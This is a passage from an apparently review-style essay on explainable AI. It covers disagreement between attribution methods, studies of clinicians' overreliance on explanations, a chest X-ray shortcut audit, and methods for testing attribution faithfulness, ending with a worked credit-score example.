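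Few practitioners resolved disagreements by asking what each method measured. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When participants thought a pair disagreed, they could choose either explanation or say that it depended. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7%. Their reasons fell mainly into three groups:

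- The method had better theory or was more recent (33%).
- The explanation matched their intuition (32%).
- LIME and SHAP suit tables (23%).

Choosing explanations because they match intuition is risky when looking for faults, because a surprising explanation may be the one that reveals a fault. One participant instead used intuition to look for faults, and took heavy weights on age and race as a sign that the data might be biased.

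Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about everyday work described arbitrary rules or no way of resolving disagreements between explanations. Only 14 people answered, of whom seven had personal rules, five didn't know what to do, and two used a measure such as fidelity.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and lets the developer control how much they disagree. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods that agree can share a fault, such as relying on unrealistic inputs. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

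### Confidence, agreement and accuracy in controlled studies

The largest synthesis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. It found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis selected studies partly for reporting statistics typical of questionnaires, so some of the correlations may compare two sets of ratings from the same people. The direction of influence is therefore uncertain, because someone who already trusts a system may rate its explanations more highly. The result also does not show whether people trusted the systems that deserved it.

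*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found in one experiment that interfaces with explanations increased both trust and overreliance, which is following the system when it is wrong. Participants with more trust were more likely to switch to the system's advice when it was right, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when the system was wrong. These effects offset each other, and trust had no significant correlation with accuracy when the person and the system initially disagreed.

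Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see predictions with or without image-based explanations. The clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. Their accuracy without a model was 73.0%.

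| Shown to clinicians | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have lowered accuracy further or reversed more than half of the loss. Even with explanations, clinicians remained well below their unaided accuracy.

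The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw the highlighted bones could have discounted the prediction. But the highlighting didn't supply a better diagnosis, and with only three biased cases, clinicians had little chance to notice a pattern.

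Explanations may also add little to a good model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% when heatmaps were added. The last gain was about 7 of 875 readings and wasn't statistically significant. The surgeons saw the three conditions in the same order, so even a real gain could have come from looking at the scan again.

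The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of them randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation and found that counterfactuals scored higher than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants weren't medical experts, and none of those three outcomes measures accuracy. Studies that test explanations on people are also a small part of the field. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) cites a paper titled *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

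These results give reason to doubt that explanations work as a safeguard, but they don't show how often explanations fail in general. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial were qualified, but they judged written cases with no patient at risk, and they couldn't examine the model over many patients. The trial ended in January 2023, and Atf and Lewis focused on systems that don't generate text or images. People may respond differently to the fluent explanations of current language models.

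### What heatmaps contributed to an audit of chest X-ray models

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used heatmaps to decide what to test next in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a study of models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They posted the work in 2020, and the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) announced its publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

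DeGrave and colleagues trained neural networks the way earlier developers had. In one dataset, the COVID-19 images came from a collection of 408 X-rays from publications and websites, and the more than 112,000 negative images came from one American hospital. A network could therefore do well by recognising where an image came from. In the second dataset, both kinds of image came from a single region.

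The problem first showed up in an ordinary accuracy test, where the networks had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other dataset. Simpler models showed the same drop. So did models tested only on positive cases where a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in how the datasets defined COVID-19 was an unlikely cause.

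The accuracy test showed that there was a problem but didn't identify the cause. The heatmaps sometimes correctly highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows, image edges and the shoulder region. The style of the letters and the patients' positions differed between the sources, so the researchers had specific features to test.

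The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image and ran the network again. In the pair they show, the positive image's log-odds of COVID-19 fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which lowered the probability only from nearly 100% to 98.8%. The negative image's log-odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the probability from about one in a million to about 50%. Pasting anything into an X-ray could disturb a network, so they also swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect.

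In another test, the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in positive images. The log-odds rose from −11.24 to −4.77, but the predicted probability was still below 1%. The shoulders' position therefore affected the output but did not determine it in this case.

Heatmaps can suggest where to look, but they don't show how much a highlighted marker matters, in which direction it shifts the prediction, or whether a network that relies on the lungs is responding to disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. The edited images showed that the highlighted features changed the prediction. The edits altered the side markers, but also the opacity of the lungs, a genuine sign of the disease.

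The audit depended on looking at many images. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, notes that groups developing COVID-19 detectors had published only one to three heatmaps each. One map that highlights the lungs is weak evidence that a model is sound, because the networks in the audit produced such maps too.

### Designs that make people check

Clinicians rarely have time to edit images and rerun a model, but a system can at least ask for their judgement before showing the model's answer. Designs that interrupt quick acceptance like this are called cognitive forcing functions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a study, *To Trust or to Think*, which found that they can reduce overreliance. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who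 found that explanations can also reduce it. The effect of an explanation probably depends on whether it makes the answer easier to verify. For example, a reader can check a highlighted sentence in a contract in seconds, but a clinician shown a highlighted patch of lung still has to make a full diagnosis.

Recording a first answer also lets researchers count how often people abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians choose an insulin dose alone, then see the model's dose, and then an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled which contribution belonged to which feature. If these false explanations changed doses as much as real ones, clinicians would be responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content. However, the researchers combined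 dose accuracy and confidence into one benefit score, so a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean more accurate doses.

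## How can an explanation be checked?

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a credit score of 500, and SHAP attributes +10 points of that to her income. The +10 can't be checked until we decide what it means. It could mean that her score is 10 points higher than it would be with an average income, that earning more would raise her score, or that income is one of the main reasons for the result. To test whether earning more would help, the lender could state a falsifiable claim, such as "raising her income by 10% raises her score", and run the model with the higher income.

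### From a number to a claim

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so it can only be judged against a definite claim, which an attribution doesn't come with. They compare eight common measures of faithfulness. Some measure how well the attributions predict changes in the output. Others measure how much the output changes when the top features change, or whether the top features are enough to keep the output as it was. They show that measures of different kinds can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

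A small model shows how this happens. It predicts a probability of $0.1 + 0.7\max(a,b) + 0.1c$, and all three features are 1 in the case to explain, so the prediction is 0.9. One explanation names $a$ as the most important feature and another names $c$:

| Named feature | Prediction with only that feature | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| $c$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Keeping only $a$ almost preserves the prediction, so the first explanation does better on a test of whether the named feature is sufficient. Removing $a$ doesn't change the prediction, because $b$ can replace it, but removing $c$ lowers the prediction by 0.1. The second explanation therefore does better on a test of what the prediction depends on. Which test is right depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation.

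The law can narrow the choice of baseline, but not always to one. US lenders who refuse credit must give the applicant the principal reasons, and the official guidance requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Shanklin and colleagues note that the guidance gives two example methods. One picks out the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below people who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants as the baseline. Two notices that both follow the guidance could therefore give different reasons for the same refusal.

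Some methods are guaranteed to pass certain tests. For example, an evaluation might check whether the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods with this property built in, such as SHAP, pass trivially.

### Asking the model directly

The impossibility theorem rules out inferring a model's local behaviour from SHAP values alone, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model instead. Two runs are enough to check a claim about one specified change, such as 10% more income, but a claim about a range of values needs more. In their experiments, they made 20 copies of each case with the feature set to evenly spaced values.

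It takes the most runs to show that a feature has no effect anywhere in a range, because the model's output could spike between two tested values. The number of runs depends on how narrow a spike can be. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, $n$ random runs across a range of width $\delta$ will detect a change of $\varepsilon$ with probability

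$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

For $L = 1$, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, each run has a 40% chance of finding the spike, so the chance that at least one of five runs finds it is 92%. A change that begins near the end of the range is easier to miss, so it makes sense to test the end point too.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the paper gives about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%, which matches a $0.4^{10}$ chance of detection per run, or about 1 in 10,000. By the same calculation, 20 features would need about 200 million runs. The limit $L$ is also usually unknown, and a random forest has none, because its predictions jump. Direct queries therefore work well for testing a specific claim but are poorly suited to searching for every possible fault.

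A direct query can also mislead if the altered input is unrealistic. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated family of changes and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. A query measures the effect directly, but if the model wasn't trained on similar changes, the result may still depend on how it extrapolates. For example, if a table contains both income and the ratio of debt to income, changing only the income produces an inconsistent row, so the lender has to recalculate the ratio before running the model. When nobody knows how a linked feature would respond, the lender can try several plausible values and see whether the conclusion changes.

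ICE curves are the natural way to check what an explanation says about a feature's direction, for a single case or a group. One falling curve refutes the claim that "a higher income always helps", and the share of falling curves shows how accurate it would be to say "usually" instead.

### A test for extrapolation

An analyst who wants to use permutation importance needs to know whether shuffling a feature takes the model far from its training data. *TRIP* tests this for random forests:

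1. Add a column of random numbers between 0 and 1 to the data, and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one feature. For each altered case, find the leaf where it lands in every tree, and measure its average distance from the training cases in those leaves.
3. Do the same for the random column. This column is independent of the other features, so shuffling it creates no unrealistic combinations.
4. Average the difference between the two distances over all cases. Then randomly swap the two distances within each case, many times, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

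The p-value is the share of random swaps that give a more extreme difference than the real one. A small p-value is evidence that shuffling the feature moves cases unusually far from the data their predictions are based on.

The first simulation had 500 cases and eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75 with each other. The p-values for those two features were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, and the medians for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also worked for two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Their correlation is zero, so a table of correlations would have missed the problem. For a group of features with a correlation of 0.25, most p-values were between about 0.3 and 0.8, and their importance scores were only slightly inflated.

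Part of the gap between ordinary and conditional permutation importance would exist even for a perfect model, as with the Boston house prices, but the paper treats the whole gap as inflation. At a correlation of 0.75, a perfect model's conditional score would be less than half its ordinary one. This doesn't affect the distance test, which uses neither score.

The test also applies only to models made of trees, because it needs their leaves. It loses power as features are added, because all distances become similar. In simulations with 50 to 150 cases, the p-values for correlated features rose as the number of features grew from 10 to 250, so the test began to miss real extrapolation. For such data, *TRIP* suggests first combining the features into a few components, and in one example it reduces 630 genes to seven components. The distances also depend on units, so income in dollars would outweigh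 age in years unless the analyst rescales them.

A small p-value also doesn't show how wrong the predictions are. To find out, an analyst can compare the predictions on shuffled and real cases, as Borgonovo and colleagues did.

### Repeating a local explanation

The analyst can check for each of the three faults of LIME described earlier. Running LIME with different random seeds shows how much the explanation varies from sampling noise, and changing the kernel width shows how much it depends on the choice of neighbourhood. A low $R^2$ indicates a poor fit, though the $R^2$ is more informative on fresh samples than on those used for the fit. With SHAP, the analyst can vary the baseline instead of the kernel width.

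Choosing the range of reasonable settings before seeing any results makes it harder to dismiss the settings that give an unwelcome answer. If a coefficient is positive at some reasonable neighbourhood widths and negative at others, the analyst shouldn't report a direction. Agreement across all the widths is weaker evidence than it seems, because every run may use the same unrealistic inputs.

### Tests with planted answers

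For most real models nobody knows the correct attribution, so researchers also test methods on artificial problems. A simple test is to create data with a known rule, train a network on them, and compare the attributions with the rule. This can fail because the network may not learn the whole rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edges, and it reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edges. The test would have wrongly penalised an attribution that correctly ignored the centre.

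They therefore set the network's weights by hand as well. The images contain patches of different colours on a plain background, and the task is to name the patch colour that covers the most pixels. The first layers detect particular colours and the later ones count the pixels of each. One of these networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, similar in size to a small trained image classifier. Every pixel in a patch matters equally. Pixels of a given patch colour raise that colour's predicted probability and pixels of the other patch colours lower it, so the correct sign of each patch pixel's attribution is known too.

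Zhang and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1, combining the share of its attribution that fell on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels it found. The pass mark was 0.5. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, passed when the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions. It failed when they scored positive and negative attributions separately, because it gave a mixture of signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. They saw similar mixtures in a network trained on photographs, for which nobody knows the correct signs.

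The result for LIME depended on the algorithm that divided the image into patches. With SAM, a recent segmentation model, LIME passed at the stricter threshold of 0.6. With Quickshift, the usual default, it failed at 0.6, and with an older algorithm by Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher it failed at 0.5. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same score, so if a patch covers part of an object and part of the background, the score must be wrong for one of them.

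Integrated Gradients was just as sensitive to its baseline. It failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a grey that is almost black.

These failures prove that the methods are not reliable for every network. They don't show how often the methods fail in practice, because the hand-built detectors respond to one exact colour and few trained networks are likely to be that selective. The threshold for passing the test is also arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones and that passing the test doesn't show that a method works in general.

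*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to tables and text, and pairs most of the tables with a hand-built network that isolates one kind of behaviour. For example, a normal temperature might lower a patient's predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. Another test covers features whose value is zero. A heart rate of 0 is extremely alarming, but a method that multiplies a slope by the feature's value would give it an attribution of 0. The tests also uncovered a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements a method, which a test on a real model could easily have missed.

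Some newer benchmarks still rely on trained networks. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains one on each of several artificial datasets with 5,000 rows and 20 features, and takes the correct attributions from the rule behind the data. It scores only the test cases that the network classified correctly, about 840 to 920 out of 1,000. This reduces the problem that Zhang and colleagues found but doesn't remove it, because a network can classify a case correctly without following that rule. The benchmark also can't detect a wrong sign on its linear dataset, because the correct attributions are absolute values.

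### Deletion tests

A deletion test can check an attribution without a known correct answer. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes it, the tester replaces the features with a baseline value one after another, starting with the feature the attribution ranks highest, and plots the model's output. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly.

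Such tests can extrapolate in the same way as the methods they are used to check. In the earlier example, the model was $f = a + 10(a-b)^2$, $a$ and $b$ were always equal in the data, and LIME gave $b$ a weight of −4.6 at $(1,1)$. Deleting $b$ by setting it to 0 raises the prediction from 1 to 11. This seems to confirm the negative weight, but LIME and the deletion test both relied on the input $(1,0)$, which never occurs.

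Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters. They added channels to their network that respond erratically to any unfamiliar colour. Then they ranked the attribution methods by three deletion-style tests and compared each ranking with the one from the planted answers. These are the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Test | Normal network | With erratic channels |
|---|---|---|
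| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N compares the total attribution of a set of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are removed. It was the most reliable of the three tests in both networks. The insertion test was useless for choosing an attribution method when there were erratic channels, and fairly weak even without them.

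The result of a check can also depend on the baseline, the value that replaces deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which changing the baseline changed the ranking of six attribution methods. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement for this reason. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports that a deliberately wrong attribution called Fake-CAM can outscore leading methods on existing measures. A high score is therefore limited evidence that an attribution is correct. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that even an excellent insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are sufficient along the sequence tested.

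The test also has to make the change that the attribution describes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* calculated attributions for features inside a language model at the last token of a text. The attributions matched the size of the measured effects better when the test altered the features only at that token than when it altered them at every token.

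### Randomisation and retraining

An older kind of test changes the model instead of the input. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and computing the attribution again. If the attribution hardly changes, it can't describe what the network learned. Researchers still use versions of this test, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* describes one that adds random noise to the layers.

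The test can reject a method but can't establish that it is right. If a method reported every SHAP value with the wrong sign, its attributions would change just as much as SHAP's when the weights changed, so it would pass. It is also unclear how much an attribution should change, especially if the noise leaves part of the network's behaviour intact.

Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to avoid the extrapolation in deletion tests. It removes the highest-ranked features from every training and test case, trains a new model on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy. The new model was trained on inputs with features missing, so it doesn't have to extrapolate to them.

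But the retrained model may work differently from the one the attribution described. If a model uses only one of two equally good thermometers, a correct attribution ranks that one first. After its removal, the retrained model uses the other and is just as accurate, so the first appears not to have mattered. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison because it changes the model. Like LOCO, ROAR is better suited to finding features that carry information the others lack. In the results collected by *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, attribution methods ranked differently under ROAR, the related ROAD test, and the insertion and deletion tests. A claim that one method is "the most faithful" is therefore incomplete unless it names the test.

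### Explanation cards

Loan applicants and doctors usually can't run these checks. Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should run them and print the results on an "explanation card", along with the conclusions a reader may and may not draw.

One of their cards is for an applicant who was refused a loan by a model trained on German credit data. It advises her to open a savings account and save 100 Deutsche Marks. According to the card, this advice still holds if she saves more than that, regardless of her housing or other loans, but it may fail if she opens a checking account, changes her job or has more dependants. The card also describes similar applicants who would get the same refusal and advice.

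The model behind this card is a decision tree, so Günther and colleagues could read these limits directly from its branches. Neural networks and large forests don't have such simple limits. A lender using one of them would have to estimate the limits from many runs, so the card's guarantee would be weaker.

Their SHAP card is for a doctor and covers a region of similar patients, such as men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressure from 112 to 160. It plots the patients' SHAP values for age with a curve fitted through them. To show whether the curve describes the effect of age, the provider varies each patient's age and runs the model. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the lines stay close to the curve, the doctor can read the curve as the approximate effect of age. In the earlier example where the SHAP values rose with age but the patient's own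 prediction fell, the lines were far apart, so the card would show the doctor that the curve shouldn't be read that way.

The dotted lines cover only the patients that the provider checked. Like any ICE curve, they can also include unrealistic patients, because they vary age while keeping a patient's maximum heart rate fixed. Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help providers meet the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act, but they have not yet tested whether people understand the cards or make fewer mistakes with them. The provider also chooses the region and the checks. Because people can deliberately make explanations misleading, a reader still has to trust the provider or have someone else repeat the checks.

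### One attribution from start to finish

The applicant with the score of 500 earns \$40,000 and owes \$16,000, so her debt is 40% of her income. Suppose the lender's model is

$$\text{score} = 700 - \text{income} - 4 \times \text{debt ratio}$$

with income in thousands of dollars and the ratio in percent. A model could learn a negative coefficient for income because, among people with the same ratio, those who earn more also owe more. If applicants earn \$50,000 on average and have an average ratio of 30%, the average score is 530. SHAP gives +10 for her income and −40 for her debt ratio.

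The claim to test is that if her income rises by 10% and her debt stays the same, her score will rise. An equal or lower score would refute it. These are the results of running the model:

| Income | Debt | Debt ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$40,000 | \$16,000 | 40% | 500 |
| \$44,000 | \$16,000 | 40%, left unchanged | 496 |
| \$44,000 | \$16,000 | 36.4% | 510.5 |
| \$80,000 | \$16,000 | 20% | 540 |
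| \$100,000 | \$16,000 | 16% | 536 |

When her income changes to \$44,000, the ratio must also change from 40% to 36.4%, because \$16,000 is 36.4% of \$44,000. With both changes, the score rises to 510.5, which is consistent with the claim. Changing only her income lowers the score to 496 and seems to refute the claim, but it creates a row with an impossible combination of values.

The other checks would not have found this mistake. A score of 496 is ordinary, so comparing the range of predictions on real and altered inputs would not have revealed it. With binning and penalties turned off, LIME would fit perfectly and give income a coefficient of −1 with every random seed and kernel width. That slope is correct when the ratio is fixed, but the ratio changes if the applicant earns more and owes the same.

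Changing the baseline exposes a weakness in the SHAP value. If the baseline is a group of applicants who earn \$30,000 on average, the value for her income is −10 instead of +10. The score of 510.5 stays the same because it doesn't depend on a baseline.

The last two rows of the table show that her score falls from 540 to 536 when her income rises from \$80,000 to \$100,000, so the lender can't tell her that earning more will always improve her score. The original claim is false for some other applicants. For example, someone who earns \$90,000 and owes \$9,000 has a score of 570, and a 10% rise in income lowers it to 564.6.

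An explanation card for this applicant could state that, if her debt stays at \$16,000, any income above \$40,000 and up to \$80,000 will give her a higher score than her current 500. It should also state that this concerns her score, not her chance of repaying the loan, and that it may not hold for anyone else. The card would be proved wrong if the model gave a score of 500 or less for even one income in that range, with her debt still at \$16,000.
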